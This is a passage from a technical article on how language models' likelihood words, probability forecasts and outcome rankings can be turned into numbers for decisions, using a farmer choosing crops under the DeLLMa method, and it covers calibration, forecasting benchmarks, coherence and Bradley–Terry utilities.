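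Survey averages also hide a lot of disagreement between people. For *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) showed 94 people sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how probable the speaker thought the event was, in steps of five percentage points. The statements were about strangers' pets, flights and lunch plans, so that participants would have no opinions of their own about them. The most common answer for a phrase made up only about 28% of the answers, on average across 14 phrases. A typical person's answers differed from the group's averages by 8.9 percentage points.

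This disagreement affects the farmer even when a program does all the arithmetic. One reason for using labels is that the farmer can check them and object. But if the farmer takes "likely" to mean 60% and the program converts it to 75%, the farmer is approving a different forecast from the one the program uses. Publishing a table of definitions is a weak remedy. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) points out that people often ignore such guidelines.

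### How language models read them

The labels come from a model, so a map based on the model's own use of the words might be better than one based on people's. Belem and colleagues gave ten models the same sentences. GPT-4's average readings differed from the human averages by 4.6 points, and Gemini's by 4.1. Seven of the ten models agreed with the most common human answers better than individual people did. Two small models did badly. OLMo 7B was off by 21.4 points and Gemma 2B by 20.2, while random answers would be off by about 25.

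Then the researchers used statements that the models could recognize as true or false, such as a correct or incorrect capital city. The question was still what the speaker believed, so the statement's truth should not have mattered. The six models that had agreed best with people gave the same phrases numbers that were 7.0 points lower on average when the statement was false. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller effect.

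It is better to ask a model what probability a word like "likely" conveys without showing it the forecast that uses the word. Suppose a farmer pastes in an agronomist's note that a frost is "likely" and asks the model for the agronomist's probability. If the model itself assigns frost a low probability, its answer may mix the agronomist's estimate with its own. Combining that answer with the model's own forecast would then count the model's estimate twice.

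Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, gave 19 models, up to GPT-5.5, eleven words and phrases on their own and asked what probability each conveys. They compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models put the words in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the rest, the models gave higher numbers. The gap was widest for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. That gap makes "possible" a poor choice for a list of labels, and DeLLMa's list leaves it out.

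A model that reads "unlikely" as a higher probability than people do will presumably also use it for higher probabilities. A map based on human surveys would then set those probabilities too low. Normalization removes some of this error, because raising all the numbers by the same proportion leaves their ratios unchanged. Petridis and colleagues found only suggestive evidence that the models' upward shift is larger for negative words such as "unlikely" and "improbable" than for positive ones, by about 2 points on average.

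DeLLMa's map is symmetric, with the numbers for opposite labels always adding up to 7 (6 + 1, 5 + 2 and 4 + 3). Models' percentages for likelihood words are nearly symmetric too, which would mean a total of 100 for opposite words. Their average numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96, compared with 85 for people. For "very likely" and "very unlikely", the totals are 96 for models and 93 for people.

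The same researchers also tested whether a model interprets likelihood words the same way it uses them. They gave the model a number from 0 to 100, asked for a word or short phrase that described it, and then asked in a separate query what number that phrase represents. The average difference between the first number and the last shows how much a forecast would change when converted to words and back. A model that always answered 50 would have an average difference of 25 points.

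| Model | Average difference (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 26.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 |

The large models are consistent enough that a farmer could ask one what probability each of its six labels means and use the answers to convert the labels into numbers. The smallest models are too inconsistent for this to be useful. However, the models in this test could use any phrase, and they might do worse when they have to pick from a fixed list.

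It seems safer to ask for a number without an explanation when building such a map. Asking for an explanation made most models' answers steadier, but it did not remove the upward shift, and it led to some failures. GPT-5.4-nano's reasoning once led it to answer 90% for "impossible". In several trials, the open model GPT-OSS-20B estimated how often the prompt's text would occur in ordinary writing instead of what "almost certain" means, and in one of these it answered 1%.

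### Fitting the map to past outcomes

Surveys of people or models show what a label means to its reader, but the farmer needs to know how often the things the model calls "very likely" actually happen. The farmer can count this from a record of the model's past forecasts. If the model called 40 outcomes "very likely" and 26 of them happened, 65% is a better number for that label than any survey result.

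Counting each label separately still leaves numbers that may not add up to 1. A better approach is to fit the weights with the normalization built in. For each past factor, the program looks up the label of the value that came true and computes the probability that a given set of weights would have assigned to it. It then searches for the weights with the lowest log loss, the average of minus the logarithm of that probability:

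log loss = −average of log( w(label of the value that came true) / sum of w over all the factor's labels )

Since only the ratios between weights matter, one weight can be fixed at 1, which leaves five to estimate. The search should also require that "likely" never gets less weight than "somewhat likely", and so on down the list, because chance could easily reverse the order of two neighbouring words in a small sample.

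For the climate answer, DeLLMa's map gives drought a probability of 50%, and the doubling map gives it 76%. The doubling map has the lower loss if drought happens (0.27 against 0.69), but the higher loss if mild improvement happens (1.66 against 1.10) or significant improvement happens (3.04 against 1.79). Over many answers with these same three labels, the doubling map would have the lower average loss only if the "very likely" value came true more than 57% of the time. That threshold would rise to as much as 75% if most of the misses fell on the "unlikely" value. For an overconfident model, DeLLMa's flat map could well be better because it would work as a crude correction, though Liu and colleagues don't present it as one.

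The obstacle to fitting the weights is a lack of data. DeLLMa's farming forecast has 16 factors, but they all describe one season, and a single drought can affect many of them. Fitting five weights to the few independent outcomes this leaves would mostly fit noise, so it would be wiser to estimate only one number, such as the ratio between neighbouring weights, which is 2 in the doubling map. A map fitted to one model's forecasts about fruit may also be wrong for another model or for questions about stocks.

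Estimating the probability of rare events takes far more data than this. Suppose a model has called 40 things "very unlikely" and none of them happened. If the true rate were 7%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 40. So 40 cases are too few to tell whether "very unlikely" means 5% or 0.05%, which the homeowner with the 0.1% threshold needs to know.

### Asking for numbers instead

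Most of these problems disappear if the model gives percentages. Nobody has to choose a map from words to numbers, a program can check the total, and the model can answer 2% or 0.05%. People also communicate probabilities better with numbers. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) presented probabilities to 1,202 participants as words, as numbers or as both. When numbers were present, with or without words, participants' interpretations agreed better with the intended scale, and they distinguished low probabilities from high ones more sharply.

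The usual objection is that a model's numbers look more exact than they are, and there is some evidence for this. An answer of 37% implies precision to one percentage point, when the model may only be able to distinguish "fairly unlikely" from "fairly likely". In the test that converted probabilities to words and back, each model's 150 trials started with 26 different numbers and ended with between 8 and 23. Some of this drop comes from the small number of phrases used in between, so it doesn't measure rounding alone. But Belem and colleagues also found that models' interpretations of a phrase were concentrated on fewer numbers than people's, and earlier research found that models stated their confidence mostly in multiples of five.

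People also round their estimates. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* describes an online quiz about likelihood phrases in which more than half of the estimates were multiples of 10 and almost a third ended in 5. One in five participants rounded every answer.

Rounding adds less error on average than labels do. Petridis and colleagues show that if all probabilities from 0 to 100 are equally common, a set of k values has an average error of at least 25/k points, which it reaches when the values are spaced as well as possible. A model that rounds to the nearest 5% is off by about 1.25 points on average. Six labels could at best achieve 25/6, or about 4.2 points, and DeLLMa's six two-value probabilities, from 14% to 86% in equal steps, are off by about 4.6. For a threshold near the middle, even 4.6 points will seldom change the decision. Near 0 and 100, however, both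 rounding and labels are harmful, and rounding can be worse. If a model rounds a 0.4% chance of a house fire down to 0%, the program will ignore the fire completely, whereas DeLLMa's map never produces a zero. For rare events, it is better to ask the model to complete "one in ___", which makes 1 in 250 as easy to write as 1 in 4.

Farmers with no feel for percentages can still object to "drought: very likely", so a program can get percentages from the model and print a label beside each one. Agronomists' notes, weather bulletins and market reports often contain only words. In that case, the farmer can use the label's whole range instead of a single number. With the water contract, "very likely" is enough to justify buying it, because the label's range of 75% to 100% lies entirely above the 60% threshold. If the contract cost $400 an acre instead of $300, the threshold would be 80%, which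 is inside the range, and the farmer would need a number.

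## How accurate and consistent the elicited probabilities are

A probability from the model helps the farmer only if it is roughly right. The farmer can't tell from one season whether it is, so researchers score forecasts over many cases. The three most common scores can give conflicting results.

### Three scores and one example

Suppose five of ten past seasons had a drought. Early signs pointed to a dry year in five of the ten, and four of those had a drought. Only one of the other five did. Forecaster A ignores the signs and gives a 50% chance of drought every time. B says 80% when the signs point to a dry year and 20% otherwise. C uses the same signs but says 90% and 10%.

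| Forecaster | Calibration error | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (always 50%) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| B (80% or 20%) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| C (90% or 10%) | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.54 |

We calculate the calibration error by grouping the forecasts by their stated probability and averaging the gaps between that probability and the share of droughts. C gave a probability of 90% five times and four droughts followed, a gap of 10 percentage points. B's Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, and its log loss is −(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) = 0.50.

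A is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the farmer. The water contract costs $300 an acre and saves $500 in a drought, so it is worth buying only when the chance of drought is above 60%. A never forecasts a chance that high, so a farmer who relies on A never buys the contract. With B or C, the farmer buys it in the five dry-looking seasons, spending $1,500 an acre and saving $2,000. A has a lower calibration error than C, but C's forecasts make the farmer more money.

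The Brier score separates the two qualities:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty, here 0.25, is the score for always giving the overall frequency of droughts. Resolution measures how much the frequency of droughts differs between the groups of forecasts. It is 0 for A and 0.09 for B and C. Miscalibration is 0 for A and B and 0.01 for C.

The Brier score and log loss are also strictly proper. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) explains that this means a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting its actual belief. Calibration error is not strictly proper, and it depends on how the forecasts are grouped. If we put all ten of C's forecasts in one group, their average of 50% matches the five droughts in ten seasons, so the calibration error is zero.

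### DeLLMa's forecasts against an even split

Liu and colleagues scored the models' farming forecasts on two of these measures. The last column below converts the log loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gave to the actual value, which is e to the power of minus the log loss.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Log loss | Typical probability of the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
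| GPT-4 | 0.062 | 1.11 | 33.0% |
| Claude 3 | 0.142 | 1.20 | 30.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.064 | 1.09 | 33.6% |
| Even split over three values | 0 | 1.099 | 33.3% |

Someone who knows nothing about farming and gives each of three values a probability of one third has a log loss of ln 3 = 1.099. GPT-4 did slightly worse than that, Claude 3 clearly worse, and Gemini 1.5 better by only about 0.01. Liu and colleagues describe the calibration of all three models as reasonable, but an even split is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one value in three comes true. We would therefore expect low calibration errors from a label map that pushes every forecast towards an even split.

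This comparison assumes three values per factor, as the farming prompt requests, and natural logarithms. Only natural logarithms give a believable result. In base 2, a log loss of 1.11 would mean a typical probability of 46% for the true value. The likeliest values in the four GPT-4 answers shown earlier have probabilities of 50%, 42%, 45% and 45%, so GPT-4 would fall just short of 46% even if its likeliest value were always the true one. In base 10, the typical probability would be 7.8%, almost exactly the lowest that the label map can produce with three values.

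GPT-4's labels may still have contained a little information, since randomly assigning the labels in those four answers to the values would have given an expected log loss of about 1.16. But the probabilities that DeLLMa used were no better than an even split. This is consistent with the trial in which GPT-4 solved only two fewer of the 120 problems when it used equal probabilities. The forecasts all concern one season, so the small differences between models mean little. The GPT-4 version dates from November 2023, after the harvest it was forecasting, so it may have had some information about the outcome.

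### How well models forecast events now

The most closely watched test is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It compares models with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on yes-or-no questions about future events. Its "market" questions come from prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket, and its "dataset" questions are about time series such as share prices and economic statistics.

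For a long time, superforecasters were more accurate than language models. In an earlier comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, they had a better Brier score (0.081) than the best model, GPT-4.5 (0.101). By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was the first model to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. In a preliminary ranking covering only dataset questions, 17 submissions were ahead of the superforecasters.

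Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the models answered different ones, so the ranking depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that some models copy the market. Given market prices in its prompt, GPT-4.5 returned the exact market price for 26 of 122 questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 forecasters with the prices they had received. As of August 11, 442 had scored worse than the price, and none had clearly beaten it after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median had not beaten it either, so these results give no reason to prefer people. They do suggest that a farmer who can find a market price for an event should start from that price.

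Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, measured how much a model adds to such a starting point. His Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster is an agent that searches the web and, after each step, updates a probability and a written summary of the evidence for and against. Murphy ran it with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 400 ForecastBench questions and combined several runs for each. The baseline was the market price or, for dataset questions, the historical frequency, without a language model. Scores are on the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), where always answering 50% gets 50 and perfect foresight gets 100.

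| Questions | Baseline without a model | Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 81.5 | 83.8 |
| Dataset | 58.3 | 62.7 |
| Overall | 69.9 | 73.3 |

The gains were statistically significant overall and on dataset questions, but not on market questions. The dataset result is more relevant to farming because avocado prices are a data series. It shows that a model with search can improve on historical frequencies, though 62.7 is still much closer to a coin flip than to certainty.

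LEAP, the method that scores each piece of evidence separately, also reduced a measure of overconfidence from 0.317 to 0.150 in the 60-question test. Chen and colleagues found that this advantage grew from 13.3 points on questions 7 days ahead to 23.3 points at 60 days, which is encouraging for a farmer looking months ahead. However, Murphy found that combining a model's likelihoods through explicit Bayesian updating was less accurate than letting the model revise its own probability. The two experiments used different models and questions, so it is unclear whether separating the evidence helps a strong model that can search for more evidence.

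Without such methods, a model can have useful knowledge and still state poor probabilities. In *CHAIN* (2026), a model asked directly for forecasts picked the right outcome 61.5% of the time, but its log loss was 0.721 and its Brier score 0.253, both slightly worse than the 0.693 and 0.250 scored by always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions. A method that organized the evidence by cause and time lowered these scores to 0.590 and 0.202.

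### Weather and prices

There is less evidence on the kind of question the farmer is asking. For weather, the farmer has a better source than a language model. Good Judgment points out that forecasts of next month's temperature come from meteorological models. An expected-utility calculation can use probabilities from different sources, so the farmer can take the chance of drought from a seasonal outlook and ask the language model about supply chains.

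The results for prices are mostly discouraging. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. The models' average Brier scores were between 0.197 and 0.216. If returns followed a bell curve with the same spread as past returns, giving the curve's fixed probabilities every day would score about 0.205. People can barely predict next-day share prices either, so this result is weak evidence about how well models predict avocado prices, which depend on harvests that a market report may describe.

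Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes*, tested whether reading the market operator's notices about outages and shortages helps predict price spikes in the Australian electricity market, where prices can jump within minutes. A language model extracted information from the notices, and a conventional statistical model used it to estimate the chance of a spike. In a test on more than 365,000 past forecasts, the notices improved predictions for the next 24 hours but not for the next hour. For the 24-hour predictions, simple rules for reading the notices did almost as well as the language model. A later test in August to October 2026 was inconclusive because only five spikes began in those two months.

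### Whether the probabilities obey the rules

A model's probabilities should also be consistent with each other. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of drought, a 75% chance that avocado yields fall if there is a drought, and a 12.5% chance that they fall otherwise. The chance of lower yields must then be 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 50%. If the model gives 35% when asked directly, its answers are inconsistent, and the farmer can see this before the harvest.

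Early models constantly gave probabilities that were inconsistent with each other. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events, half of them about English weather. They tested rules such as P(A) + P(B but not A) = P(A or B). The models tended to break these rules in the same direction as people do. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that each answer is pulled towards 50%. For example, suppose the pull turns a belief p into 0.8p + 0.1. Beliefs of 30% in A and 20% in B but not A then become 34% and 26%, which add up to 60%, while the 50% belief in A or B stays at 50%. The larger models broke the rules by less.

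Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, tested models on claims with no settled answer. They asked separately for the probability of each claim and of its negation, which should add up to 100%. GPT-4o's totals were off by more than 10 points for 59% of the pairs. In 34% of cases, GPT-4o also failed to give a more specific version of a claim a lower probability than the original. The 34% somewhat overstates the inconsistency because ties counted as failures.

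The best models of late 2026 do much better. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether seven models followed the rule from the drought example. Each prompt contained some records, such as an equipment inspection log, and Potash asked for the overall probability and its components in separate conversations. The overall probability a model gave differed from the one computed from its components by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, was the least consistent, with an average gap equivalent to about nine points near 50%. Models did well when the prompt stated every number, and some did badly on claims with several linked parts.

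Some of these gaps are noise. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's mostly changed direction when Potash reworded the question, so averaging several wordings would reduce it. Much of Gemini's gap remained in every wording. In all seven models, larger gaps went with larger errors against the true probability, so the farmer can treat a large gap as a warning. But the gap doesn't show which number to discard. When Gemini's answers disagreed widely, the computed one was usually closer to the truth, while Haiku's direct answers had a smaller average error than its computed ones.

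Andrews and Sarkar measured consistency by betting against the model. In one case, a model put the chance of a stock's return falling in one range at 40.00%, in the next range at 38.33%, and in either range at 81.67%. Someone who bought the first two bets and sold the third at those prices would profit whatever the stock did. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. The guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 cents to 20 cents across the 15 models, and models with smaller guaranteed profits generally had better Brier scores.

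They then varied the prompt for GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent model. Irrelevant remarks, such as one that the user's phone battery was at 70%, made it less consistent. Asking about all 14 ranges and combinations in one prompt removed almost all the inconsistency. Averaging repeated answers helped little, because 95% of the answers were identical every time.

DeLLMa elicits probabilities for all the values of a factor together and rescales them to sum to 1, so the probabilities within each factor are always consistent. This doesn't show that they are accurate, since an even split would also be consistent. Checking consistency across factors is more informative, for instance by asking about yields with and without a drought, as above.

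### Correcting forecasts with past cases

Forecaster C's 90% meant 80%, and a farmer who knows this can simply make the substitution. Recalibration does the same for a whole range of probabilities. A common method, Platt scaling, works on log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p):

log-odds(corrected) = a × log-odds(stated) + b

A program chooses the a and b that give the lowest log loss on past forecasts. For forecaster C, a = 0.63 and b = 0 turn 90% into 80% and 10% into 20%. Setting a below 1 corrects overconfidence, and b shifts all forecasts up or down. When a is positive, the correction never changes the order of the forecasts, so it can't supply missing information. No choice of a and b would make forecaster A distinguish a dry year from a wet one.

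If a new forecasting system adds market reports and also refits its probabilities, a better Brier score may come from the refitting alone. Lin and colleagues therefore compared their system with one they refitted in the same way but without the notices.

Recalibration helps most when decisions depend on a fixed threshold. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested small models that return a confidence with each decision. In one setting, a wrong automatic action counted as a loss equal to ten human reviews, so the model should act alone only when its confidence is above 90%. With its original probabilities, a multilingual model called Laya had an average loss of 0.99 reviews per item, hardly better than having a person review everything. A one-number correction reduced this to 0.79. But a correction that works on average can fail at extreme probabilities. When a wrong action counted as a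 hundred reviews and the threshold rose to 99%, the same kind of correction raised the English version of Laya's loss from 0.83 to 1.01.

A correction can also fail on new subjects. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), corrections fitted on other subject areas for models that grade answers raised the expected cost of decisions from 0.507 to 0.728, because they pushed many good answers below the acceptance threshold. A correction can also fail when the frequency of events changes over time. In the electricity data, a spike followed within 24 hours in 14.0% of the earlier cases but only 1.56% of those in late 2026, so a correction fitted to the earlier period would predict about nine times as many spikes as occurred in the later one. Strong forecasters may have little to correct. Murphy found no clear overall gain from Platt scaling with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

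The farmer's main difficulty is finding past cases, as with fitting a label map. A model's training data may include how the 2021 season turned out, so a fair test needs seasons that came after that data ended. For a recent model, there may be one such season or none.

With so few cases, it makes sense to concentrate on forecasts near the decision threshold. For the $300 water contract, a forecast of 95% when the true chance of drought is 80% loses the farmer nothing, but a forecast of 55% when the true chance is 65% leads the farmer to skip a contract worth $25 an acre on average. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) makes the general point that the average error in a set of probabilities does not determine the loss from the resulting decisions.

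If the model's probabilities are never off by more than 10 points, only forecasts between 50% and 70% can lead to the wrong choice about this contract, so the farmer should first check how often droughts followed those forecasts. The range to check changes with the contract. At $425 an acre the threshold is 85%, and C's overconfidence, which was harmless when the threshold was 60%, now makes the farmer buy in five seasons and lose $125 an acre.

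## Putting values on the outcomes

Besides probabilities for the weather, prices and yields, the farmer needs a utility for each crop in each state. The utilities can come from a formula the farmer supplies, preferences elicited from the model, or values inferred from past choices. DeLLMa elicits preferences from the model.

### A formula or table from the user

For a farmer who wants income, price times yield is a sensible utility. At current figures, avocados bring in $6,974 an acre. If the price rises by 10% and the yield falls by 10%, they bring in $6,904 (2,673 × 2.583). A program can repeat this calculation for every state without a language model, and the farmer can check each step.

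Liu and colleagues use this formula to determine which crop was best, but DeLLMa does not use it to choose one because its bins, such as "increase" and "decrease", are too vague to multiply. With numerical bins or percentiles, the formula would have been enough to choose a crop.

A formula for utility can omit something that matters. The farmer in DeLLMa's prompt wants to "maximize my profit", but price times yield is revenue. The formula should subtract costs, because a crop that brings in $1,000 more per acre but costs $1,500 more in water and labour is the worse choice.

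When the outcomes are not amounts of money, the user can fill in a table of penalties instead. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of triage decisions in Nigerian primary care, has three of these tables. The table for clinics that can refer patients freely gives a missed emergency a penalty of 50. The table for areas where hospitals are nearly full gives an unnecessary escalation a penalty of 8 and a missed emergency only a moderate penalty.

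### Having the model rank outcomes

Without a formula, it is often easier to judge which of two outcomes is better than to give each a score. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) found that comparisons by people can even give more accurate estimates than their direct scores, provided that the comparisons contain little enough noise. DeLLMa collects comparisons from the model in six steps:

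1. A program draws 64 states from the forecast.
2. It pairs each state with every action, so that all crops face the same 64 seasons. With avocados and grapes, this makes 128 state-action pairs.
3. It shuffles the pairs and divides them into overlapping batches of 32. In the farming problems, each batch shares a quarter of its pairs with the next one. In the stock problems, it shares half.
4. The model ranks each batch from best to worst, given the user's goal.
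5. The program converts each ranking into pairwise preferences. It can use all pairs, which gives 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 preferences per batch, or only the top item against the rest, which gives 31.
6. It fits a Bradley–Terry model to the preferences, which gives each state-action pair a score.

The batches overlap so that outcomes in different batches can be compared. Without shared outcomes, there would be no way to tell whether the best outcome in one batch is worse than the worst in another.

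### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model turns pairwise preferences into scores. It assumes that each item i has a score uᵢ and that the probability of preferring i to j depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(uᵢ − uⱼ)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) also gives an equivalent form, in which each item has a strength γᵢ = e^(uᵢ) and the probability is γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ).

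Suppose the farmer asks a model 15 times about each pairing of three outcomes: X (avocados at a high price), Y (grapes at an ordinary price) and Z (avocados at a low price). The model prefers X to Y 10 times, Y to Z 10 times and X to Z 12 times. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these answers exactly:

- X against Y: 4 / (4 + 2) = 2/3, or 10 times in 15
- Y against Z: 2 / (2 + 1) = 2/3, or 10 times in 15
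- X against Z: 4 / (4 + 1) = 4/5, or 12 times in 15

The scores are the natural logarithms of the strengths: 1.39, 0.69 and 0. In general, a program finds the scores by maximum likelihood, which means choosing those that make the observed preferences most probable. According to the course slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, the program raises an item's score when the item wins more often than predicted and lowers it when the item wins less often. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the model's predictions, because the model uses only the differences between scores.

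DeLLMa has much less evidence about each pairing, since any two state-action pairs appear together in at most two batches. Suppose X, Y and Z are ranked together only once, in that order. X then ranks above Y in every comparison, so the fit keeps improving as the gap between their scores grows, without limit. To get finite scores, the program has to penalize large ones. The size of the gaps then depends on the strength of this penalty, which is unrelated to the crops being compared.

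Averaging strengths instead of scores can also change the program's decision. For a gamble with a 50% chance of X and a 50% chance of Z, the average score is (1.39 + 0) / 2 = 0.69, the same as the score of Y, so the gamble and Y are equally good. The average strength is (4 + 1) / 2 = 2.5, compared with 2 for Y, so the gamble is better. DeLLMa's code normalizes the scores with a softmax, a function that converts them into strengths adding up to 1. The model's preferences don't determine whether scores or strengths are the right utility.

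### Why rank scores are not dollars

Suppose there are three equally likely states. Action A pays 10, 9 or 8, in thousands of dollars, and action B pays 100, 1 or 0. Ranking the six outcomes and giving 6 points to the best and 1 to the worst produces this table:

| State | A pays | A's rank score | B pays | B's rank score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 100 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
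| Mean | 9 | 4 | 33.7 | 3 |

B's mean payoff is almost four times A's, but A has the higher mean rank score. The ranking is correct, but it doesn't show that 100 is far above 10 while 10 is only just above 9. If B's best payoff were 11 instead of 100, every rank would stay the same, but B's mean payoff would fall to 4 and A would be the better action. A calculation that uses only ranks therefore can't get both cases right.

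Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to this single ranking doesn't help. If the penalty treats high and low scores alike, the scores are symmetric around the middle. The scores for B's best and worst outcomes cancel out, leaving the below-average score for its payoff of 1. The scores for A's payoffs of 9 and 8 also cancel out, leaving the above-average score for its payoff of 10, so A wins again.

Averaging strengths instead makes the answer depend on the penalty. If each outcome has twice the strength of the next one down, the strengths are 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. B's total is then 32 + 2 + 1 = 35 and A's is 16 + 8 + 4 = 28, so B wins. If each outcome has only 1.5 times the strength of the next, A wins by 10.7 to 10.1.

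Using only the top item of each ranking causes the opposite error. The payoff of 100 then beats the other five, which tie, so B wins. But B also wins when its best payoff is only 11, even though its mean payoff is then less than half of A's.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves a similar result for training chatbots on people's preferences. No method that uses only records of which answer a person preferred can always find the chatbot the person would like best. Correcting a spelling mistake and correcting dangerous medical advice can both win nearly 100% of comparisons, although the medical correction matters far more.

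### When Bradley–Terry scores do measure amounts

Bradley–Terry scores avoid this problem if the judge chooses the worse outcome fairly often when the two are close in value, and less often as the gap widens, at the rates given by the formula. There must also be enough repeated comparisons to measure these error rates. Suppose a judge prefers $10 to $9 in 51.2% of comparisons and $100 to $10 in 98.9%. The formula gives score differences of about 0.05 and 4.5, so the second gap is 90 times the first, as it is in dollars. A judge who can read the numbers prefers the larger amount nearly every time in both cases, so the comparisons no longer show how much larger the second gap is.

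Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the model fits exactly if and only if the odds of preferring one item to another equal a ratio of two numbers, one for each item. The odds therefore multiply. In the three-outcome example, the odds were 2 to 1 for X over Y and 2 to 1 for Y over Z, so they had to be 4 to 1 for X over Z, which matches the 12 wins to 3. When the condition fails, fitting returns the closest approximation the model allows.

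Passing this test doesn't prove that the scores are the right utilities. For example, a judge's odds of preferring one payoff to another might equal the ratio of the payoffs, so that the odds are 10 to 1 for $100 over $10 and 2 to 1 for $10 over $5. The model fits these odds perfectly, but the strengths are proportional to dollars and the scores to the logarithm of dollars. Averaging the strengths can lead to a different decision than averaging the scores.

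One solution is to ask people how much better one outcome is than another. Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgments from five people about how much they would pay to replace one chatbot answer with another. A chatbot trained on these amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained only on which answer won. Some of this advantage is expected, because the first chatbot had learned from the same kind of data it was tested on. Giving an amount took people roughly 6% to 10% longer than just choosing, which seems worthwhile for learning how much better one answer is.

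Another solution is to test the scores against gambles. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) had language models choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted utilities to their choices with a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model. Some outcomes were lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. The paper compared each lottery's fitted utility with the average utility of its possible results, and the difference was smaller for more capable models. This suggests that comparisons can contain information about how much a model prefers one outcome to another. DeLLMa's batches can't be checked this way because they contain no lotteries.

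Ranks may still have been an acceptable substitute in the farming problems. At the prices and yields in the prompts, six of the seven fruits bring in between about $4,600 and $11,100 an acre, so none of those six is an outlier like B's payoff of 100. Ranks are riskier for stocks, where one share can rise much more than the others.

### Counting likelihood twice

A utility should not depend on how likely the outcome is. In DeLLMa, the program already accounts for likelihood by sampling likely states more often.

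However, the ranking prompt repeats all the model's likelihood labels above the list of state-action pairs. In one published answer, GPT-4 explains its preference for a pair partly by writing that it includes a continued drought, "which is very likely", and adds that it gives priority to cases in which a crop's price "is likely to increase".

This can change the decision. In the following example, the figures are revenue per acre:

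| Crop | Drought (60%) | Ordinary season (40%) | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grapes | $6,000 | $3,000 | $4,800 |
| Avocados | $4,000 | $7,000 | $5,200 |

Avocados are better by $400. Suppose the ranking gives utilities already multiplied by each state's probability. Grapes get 3,600 and 1,200, and avocados get 2,400 and 2,800. Weighting these by 60% and 40% again gives 2,640 for grapes and 2,560 for avocados, so grapes come first. This has the same effect as raising the probability of drought from 60% to 69%.

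A model's explanation may not reflect how it arrived at its ranking, so we can't tell from the published answers how large the effect was. Having the model rank the same batches with and without the labels could measure it. Omitting the labels has no downside, and the prompt can include an instruction to treat each state as certain.

The published rankings depart from the farmer's goal in another way. For a choice between apples and grapefruit, the figures in the prompt imply revenue of $4,636 an acre for apples and $11,119 for grapefruit. GPT-4's top-ranked outcome was to plant apples in a season when apple prices rise, apple yields stay the same, and grapefruit prices and yields both rise. Apple prices would have to rise by 140% to match even grapefruit's current revenue. A shuffled batch of 32 outcomes almost certainly includes some in which the farmer plants grapefruit, so GPT-4 was not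 ranking by price times yield.

Even so, apples turned out to be the better crop that year, and DeLLMa counted this problem as solved. GPT-4's answer may have reflected well-founded doubts about the grapefruit figures, but those doubts should have been in the forecast, where the farmer could see and change them.

### Comparing the rankings with human judgments

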